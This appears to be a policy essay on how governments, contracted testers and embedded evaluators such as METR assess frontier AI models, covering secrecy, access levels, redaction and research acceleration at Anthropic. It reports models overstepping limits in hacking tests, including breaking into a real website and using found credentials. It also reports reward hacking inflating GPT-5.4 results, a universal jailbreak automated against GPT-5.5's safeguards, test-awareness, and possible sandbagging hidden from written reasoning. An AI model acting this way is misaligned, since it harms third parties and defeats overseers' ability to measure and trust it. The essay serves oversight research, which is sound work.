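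There are two serious arguments for the secrecy. The first is that developers may be franker with a government that keeps their information confidential, and are more likely to hand over a model without safeguards if the results won't appear in the press. The second is that some of the expertise is classified. People write better tests of hacking ability if they know what the most skilled attackers can already do, and the NSA knows more about that than any private evaluator. Budd, who wants CAISI to publish again, accepts this second point. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), his office reproduces a letter in which he praises the NSA's expertise and asks the administration to let the two agencies work together.

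Both arguments justify keeping the test questions and the details of an attack secret, but they are weaker reasons for withholding every result. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the British signals intelligence agency, and still publishes success rates, numbers of attempts and the limitations of its tests, none of which would help someone break into a network. The fear that a tester could lose access by publicising results is harder to dismiss, because AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 within weeks of describing what Mythos 5 had done. If the publicity was Anthropic's reason, it supports making access compulsory as much as withholding results.

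The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the NSA's work without declassifying it. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluation standards, and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres have staff with security clearances and take no money from AI developers. But they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the companies.

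### Political direction

A government tester may have no stake in a company's sales but still answer to politicians who have a stake in them or a quarrel with the company. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks.

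None of this shows that anyone has altered a test result. Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was continuing its testing and research as before, and the center had a reputation for having some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. But outsiders can't check whether politics has affected findings that the center doesn't publish. Publishing a result that embarrassed an American company would be better evidence of the center's independence than any assurance from the Commerce Department.

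AISI is also close to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the government hopes that AI will bring economic growth. The announcement of AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the findings as a way to gain those benefits while keeping the public's trust. What AISI publishes, including about its own accident, gives readers more reason to trust it than its position in government does.

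In July, Transformer described a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the American center's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million, but its prospects in the current Congress were poor. A legal mandate would make the center harder for a president to sideline. Even with a mandate and more money, the public would not see the center's results unless the law also required it to publish them.

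## Outside testing arranged by developers, and proposals for deeper access

Nonprofits and private companies also test models before release, under contracts with the developers. These contracts determine which version of the model the testers receive, how long they have it and what they may publish.

### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces passages from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidential information and factual errors. The clause doesn't limit the company to those grounds, so under its terms OpenAI could refuse a report because it disliked the conclusions.

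This gives OpenAI more control than a right to redact details would, because it can stop the whole report. The public sees only the reports that OpenAI approved. OpenAI names three that testers published after its review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. OpenAI may never have refused a report for being critical, but the terms of the agreement are confidential, which could make it hard for a tester to explain why a report never appeared.

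The definition of confidential information covers everything a non-public model produces, including work that testers create by using one. A "non-public model" can be a single version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the tester wants to publish, so launching the finished model doesn't let testers write about earlier ones. If a team found a dangerous ability in a version without safeguards, and OpenAI released only the version with safeguards, the finding would apparently stay confidential until OpenAI approved it. Another passage lifts most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will be long out of date.

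OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results, but a tester who wants another contract still has a reason to please the client.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight companies. It found no mention of such testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The table shows the other five. Many of the details, including those for xAI and Z.ai, come from the companies' own survey answers.

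| Company and model | Outside testers named | What testers may publish | Who controls the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction | Anthropic wrote its own summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and both government institutes | Pre-release findings with OpenAI's approval; independent tests of the released model without it | OpenAI, which has the final say on the system card |
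| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Not stated | Google staff, who also rated the severity of what testers found |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Their own reports, without approval, once the model is out | Not stated |

OpenAI's exemption for released models covers tests that any customer could run, but tests that depend on its cooperation need its approval. OpenAI shows testers its summary of their work before publication so that they can correct factual errors. However, it has the final say on the system card, so testers can't insist that it include an unfavorable finding.

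Google let outside testers choose their own methods, but its own experts rated how harmful the model's outputs were and wrote the reports. People can agree on what a model wrote but disagree about whether it would help an attacker, so the findings depend heavily on these ratings. Google didn't name the testers, so readers couldn't ask them whether they agreed with the ratings.

Z.ai reported the freest terms for outside testing, though a tester's right to publish helps readers only if the tester uses it. Z.ai's tester belongs to a Chinese government ministry and looked at what the company called "general safety issues".

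### Three functions of outside assessment

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by rerunning a test, asking whether it measures the right thing, or following the reasoning from the results to the decision. OpenAI arranged such a review for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Someone might retrain them to give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI did such retraining itself to estimate the worst case. Because few organisations outside the large labs could repeat this work, OpenAI spent several weeks showing outside assessors its methods and results. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which suggestions it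 adopted and why it rejected others. The Frontier Model Forum points out that reviewing a method can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

A robustness assessment tests a developer's claim by a different method. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK AISI a set of malicious hacking requests that the model's safeguards were meant to stop. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across the requests. They then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a tool that reapplied the pattern at every turn of a conversation. This is strong evidence against the safeguards, even though OpenAI supplied the requests. The forum adds that a developer's own staff can do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams responsible for the original tests and safeguards. Their findings might well be sound, but they would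 still be self-reported.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks. OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answer any request. The specialists scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. Their scores helped OpenAI assess the models, but the specialists had to guess what a novice could do with the answers, and OpenAI decided how much weight to give those guesses.

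A system card can describe all this work as external testing, although confirmation, the kind most relevant to threshold decisions, seems to be rare.

### OpenAI's position in 2026

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI said that outside evaluation reports should state whether the test supports a claim about what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds, or how models compare. The type of claim affects the choice of harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its work and lets it retry. A fair comparison needs the same setup for every model, while a claim about the most a model can do needs the setup that suits that model best.

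The playbook gives examples of how much these choices matter. In one AISI test, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

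Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in a control condition. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to such reasoning since GPT-5. Without that access, Apollo could have reported only the reassuring finding that the model answered correctly.

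OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to include a run with Codex. The advice should improve the tests, since the company knows its models well, but testers who rely on it can't easily tell whether it is complete. The disclosures OpenAI recommends are subject to confidentiality, so a contract can still prevent them. The playbook also doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment.

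On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits in two outside hacking evaluations. One was the AISI test described in the last section, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the other, Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The made-up target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site.

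OpenAI responded by promising to review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and sets rules for isolation, monitoring and stopping. The review would also cover requests from testers for internet access or weaker safeguards. Screening these requests may prevent another accident, but it also lets a developer turn down the tests most likely to embarrass it. Outsiders could not tell whether a refusal was meant to prevent an accident or avoid embarrassment unless OpenAI published its reasons.

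In September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). An accompanying document set out four areas for assessment and seven principles for conducting it. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*) describes the first area as independent assessment of safety cases, from training through internal use to release. Several assessors would take the parts that suited their expertise. They would ask, among other things, whether the training rewards deception or getting round restrictions.

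OpenAI wants assessors to test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop models from giving people meaningful help with cyber or biological attacks. It also wants authorised tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions.

If assessors can refuse the redaction requests that the principles allow, they would have more freedom than under the 2025 contracts, which required OpenAI's approval. Much depends on how OpenAI carries out these plans. OpenAI started its first embedded assessments in November, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

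### Why a model's outputs may not be enough

Structured access lets outsiders study a model in controlled ways without the developer handing it over. The model can stay on the developer's servers while outsiders use an interface that allows more than the public product does. Toby Shevlane proposed the approach in 2022 as an alternative to releasing AI systems openly, and later researchers applied it to outside testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on both Shevlane's proposal and the later research.

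Charnock and colleagues also draw on a 2024 argument by Stephen Casper and others that black-box access (access to outputs only) is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so whether they find a problem depends heavily on which inputs they try. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Casper is one of Charnock's co-authors, so the 2026 paper is not an independent endorsement of the argument.

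Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with access to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token, can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. But the tester has to supply the exact wording, and a model that reasons before answering may reach the same content through many different chains of reasoning.

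With deeper access, testers can fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), which may bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. They can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs that it is withholding something. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would affect the output, to search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards.

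Some of the most important outside findings, such as AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview, needed no access to a model's internals. Deeper access matters most when testers find no sign of a capability, because it helps them tell whether the model lacks it or they failed to elicit it.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, each including everything in the level below.

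| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs and written reasoning; versions from different points in training; a version without safety training; filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds full activations and gradients, more flexible fine-tuning and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, the system prompt, statements about in-house results, and details of safeguards | Adds tool settings and a detailed description of in-house test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full in-house reports and transcripts, and staff access rules |
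| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capabilities | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the results |

These levels correspond roughly to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Some people describe access to a version with reduced safeguards as grey-box, but Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box because the tester still sees only the model's output.

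The levels are one interpretation of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, but acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement. They think companies could already offer AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

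Even AL1 would give testers more time than many get. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given testers more than 20 business days. But xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that its longest period of access was more than five weeks, or at least 25 business days, which would be an exception. xAI didn't name the tester, so readers couldn't check the claim with them.

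Companies can make up for some limits on testers' access. For example, log-probabilities help testers who are short of time get more precise results from fewer samples. But testers with only three days can make little use of a large set of internal documents, and some backdoors are hard to find from outputs alone, even with complete documentation.

### One claim at each level

Larch, the fictional developer from the first section, claimed that even with its model's safeguards off, people with no laboratory training plan dangerous procedures no better with the model than with a search engine.

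A tester with AL1 access could give volunteers the version without safeguards and compare their plans with those of a group using a search engine. If the volunteers with the model did much better, Larch's claim would be false. If they did no better, the tester could conclude that the model gave them no measurable help when used with their prompts and tools. The model might still have had knowledge that they failed to draw out, or it might have underperformed on purpose. Reading the model's reasoning would help detect deliberate underperformance, but a model can leave its intent out of the reasoning it writes.

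With AL2 access, the tester could fine-tune the model on examples of good laboratory planning and repeat the trial. If the model did not improve, it would be less likely that the first trial had missed a hidden ability. A large improvement would be harder to interpret, because the training might have taught the model something new. That result would still matter to anyone worried about attackers who could fine-tune the model.

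AL3 access would let the tester look inside the model for signs of withheld knowledge and check whether the training data contained the test questions. Full in-house reports could also show whether Larch had published only its most reassuring result, though the tester would still depend on Larch to hand them all over.

Advocates of frontier AI auditing use a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit supports. It runs from a time-limited audit of a system at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4 that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that Larch's claim fitted the evidence for one version of the model, but would have to assume Larch's records were genuine. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out significant deception, such as a hidden test result or a swapped model, and keep checking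 as Larch changed its product. Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance, because a tester could have every item in AL3 for a month and still not know whether Larch had tampered with the files.

### Testing without permission

Researchers can avoid contracts that govern publication by testing the public product without asking the developer. But the developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, and researchers who find a jailbreak may lose their accounts or face legal action. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. A law could give the same protection.

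A company that promises not to sue researchers can still stop their work by closing their accounts. OpenAI is willing to let outsiders publish independent tests of released models, but that alone doesn't protect them from losing access. A useful safe harbour would therefore protect access as well, and let researchers appeal to someone outside the company.

The main objection to protecting good-faith researchers is that people caught misusing a model could say they were doing research. Researchers could register their plans in advance with an independent body, which would make a false excuse easier to spot. If the company alone decided who was acting in good faith, it could withhold protection from its sharpest critics.

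Safe harbour would do most for claims about safeguards, which researchers can test on the public product.

### Costs and remedies

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and in some circumstances people with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct some of its weights. An evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Leaked records of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan an attack.

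Charnock and colleagues think that measures from other industries can address most of these risks. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give testers temporary accounts, limit each person's access to what the work requires, and show the most sensitive documents only on site. These measures take staff time, though a dedicated contact person and shared standards would reduce it. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. Those assessments are weak support because most involved shallow access, and a company willing to give testers a week with a model's outputs may still have good reason to hesitate to share its gradients.

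Some protections also conflict. Developers can use audit trails to check whether a tester misused a model, but the trails can expose test questions that the tester wants to keep private. Google, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they do not log or retain what testers enter or receive. After the accidents of summer 2026, somebody needs to watch high-risk tests as they run. The tester could monitor them and keep the logs, then share the relevant part with the developer if something went wrong.

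Non-disclosure agreements reduce leaks by restricting what testers can tell the public. A better compromise would keep prompts, attack methods and trade secrets confidential but guarantee publication of the claim tested, the access testers had, the number of attempts and the conclusion.

Longer testing creates a different problem, because the developer may change the model in the meantime. OpenAI gave its GPT-5 testers early versions as well as release candidates. xAI told the institute that it had released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the final safety tests, but outsiders have no simple way to check such a statement.

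One solution starts with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. Larch could publish the fingerprint of the tested model. It would then have to show that the model serving customers had the same fingerprint, without revealing the weights. It could do this with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that can produce a signed record of which program and weights it ran. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which can show mathematically that an answer came from weights with that fingerprint while keeping them secret.

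Charnock and colleagues discuss both techniques as ways to give outsiders deeper access while protecting secrets. They warn that these tools need to become more efficient for very large computations and less burdensome to operate. Checking that the weights match would also not be enough, because the system prompt, filters and tools can change how the same model behaves. The fingerprint would have to cover those too.

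Until these methods are practical, testers can ask the same questions before and after release. A clear change in the pattern of answers would show that the system had changed, although similar answers would not prove it was the same.

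## Evaluators working inside the companies

Even a tester with full access to a finished model's internals can't see how much the model speeds up its developer's research or which unreleased models the staff already use. Evaluators embedded in the company might see both. In September 2026, Amodei committed to taking in some embedded evaluators, which soon led to an arrangement with METR.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

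Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. METR publishes its own results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto these results but can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

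Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. Anthropic shows evaluators material that it considers too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, and the evaluators then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

METR is also one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot, where access is more restricted. Even full access achieves little if the evaluators have too few people to use it or the company ignores them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) identifies both dangers and proposes that evaluators organise their work around a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and report on them publicly.

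Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Both see the institution's records and talk to its staff every day. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank supervisor works for a government and has a legal right to the records, and the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave.

METR also depends more on publication than bank examiners do. American bank examiners' reports are confidential by law, so the public doesn't see their evidence either, but regulators can act on it by ordering a bank to change its practices. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Its influence depends on what it can tell other people, so redactions weaken it more than they would weaken a regulator.

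### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On November 5, METR published two reports based on its work inside Anthropic. The longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), addresses whether the company's models are improving faster than before and how much of any change is due to AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, starting a month before Amodei's public commitment. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and the use of AI.

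METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
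| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same kind of analysis with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the estimate also depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Estimates at the bottom of the range show hardly any acceleration.

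METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later jump, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and they consist of tasks with gradable answers. Progress on open-ended work could be slower.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large role when the pace first picked up in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not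 agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate is compatible with overall progress only doubling, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

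Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers would need to double the rate of overall progress. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods contribute two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

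Better methods require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra's simple model treats these as equally important, so labour has to grow by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. That is close to the staff's figure of 12, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and squaring magnifies any error in the first step.

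Much of the data behind these estimates doesn't exist outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Scores for newer internal models make that much harder to believe, and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. METR also learned when most employees first got access to each model. That date can be months before the public launch, and it is the only availability date for a model the company never releases.

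According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report had already disclosed one unreleased model, Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. Customers could not have tested it. METR didn't test the unreleased models either and, according to Brinsa, neither requested nor received access to them. Its analysis was independent but relied mostly on scores that Anthropic had produced. Interviews and several kinds of internal record give an evaluator some chance of noticing a misleading score, but less than rerunning the benchmark would.

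### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The version below groups that evidence by question, drawing on Bot Mutiny's summary and Cotra's reading of the report.

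| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | AECI results, including those for internal models | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | A guess of about 80%, staff polls and some remarks from interviews | METR's reasons for the guess |
| What could slow it down? | The conclusion that METR saw no clear bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks |
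| What will happen next? | Researchers' reports of "signs of life" in more autonomous work by AI | Internal forecasts |

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because a detailed account of how it sped up its research would help rivals do the same, and a faster race is one of the dangers that embedded evaluators are supposed to help address. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which reason was behind any particular redaction.

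METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team did not fully agree on the final estimate. This makes the redactions a bigger drawback, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, so had to rely on colleagues' conclusions much as the public does.

A company's formal powers are a poor guide to how much it removes. Anthropic could redact the review of the misalignment section of its August risk report, or veto it entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and expected later work to have different terms. Two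 weeks later, METR published the acceleration assessment, which drew on far more internal data, and Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence.

The difference is probably due mostly to subject matter. An argument about why a model is unlikely to be dangerous contains fewer trade secrets than measurements of how a company trains its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted. Redaction may therefore be most harmful in reports on training and research speed, where outsiders have the fewest other sources.

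METR has tried to make redactions visible even when it can't reverse them. Under the risk assessment approach it published in October, METR can disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on what the company removed. This improves on the 2025 OpenAI contracts, which let the company withhold approval for a whole report. Readers of the November assessment know where its published evidence is limited and can give its conclusions less weight.

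Outside readers still can't repeat METR's analysis. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making any secrets public, which would test it better than another article about the redacted version. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see the full report.

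### A low risk and a threshold possibly crossed

METR's other November report concerns a claim Anthropic had already made in public. In the August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's main software.

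Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a doubling in the rate of progress counts as an early warning. According to Cotra's explanation of the July version, a model meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from inputs such as extra compute.

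METR could compare the public risk report with a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

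The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess but misled by omitting how close that guess was to two. If an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too low as too high, the true figure has almost an even chance of exceeding two. Anthropic's view that its estimate was probably too high lowers that chance, but readers would not guess from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the company considered a doubling plausible. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

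METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the danger is serious. A model can double the pace of research by helping people run more experiments, yet be unable to do the most important parts of the work alone. METR described AI at Anthropic this way even in October. Crossing the threshold is a reason to expect stronger models sooner and to prepare for them.

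The definition also leaves room for argument about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the autumn. METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher. If the overall pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of only 1.8. On a strict reading, the company could still be short of the threshold. Cotra, who reads the policy as requiring a doubling that is plausibly due to AI, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. The company told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

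METR had found a different kind of fault in Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

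Testing a model's outputs would not have exposed the miscounted answer or the difference between the public and private estimates. But the February review needed much less access than an employee has. Anthropic could let several organisations examine its surveys and private risk reports without having any of their evaluators work inside the company.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because of METR's personal ties, its size and Anthropic's ability to take away any power it has. The essay appeared on September 16, four days after Amodei's.

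METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but can't prove that anyone intended the money for METR.

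The funding link looks weaker than the social one. In August METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, and a $10 million grant would be about a seventh of that. METR has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone for tokens or access. But friendships, which financial accounts don't record, can lead an evaluator to judge an ambiguous result generously without being dishonest, and the redacted evidence left plenty of room for such judgments.

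Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to be independent. They shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion better than the operational one. A rule against equity doesn't cover friendships or future jobs. During the acceleration assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, but readers can't see whether the reviewer changed anything.

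METR's publications are also some evidence of its independence. A few weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR said that the company's public report understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, so its main estimate doesn't seem to come from a prior belief. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in both the February and August reports. Nobody has yet seen how either side would behave if METR thought a model was too dangerous to keep using.

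Gyges' objection about numbers has become harder to dismiss since the assessment. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. In eleven weeks, two and a half people could answer one question about research speed, with many caveats, but could not also have watched how the company secured its weights, responded to alerts and trained its next model. More money will help METR hire, but people who understand frontier training are scarce and the companies can pay them more.

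An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's own equipment should reduce the risk, but it also lets Anthropic see more easily what they are doing.

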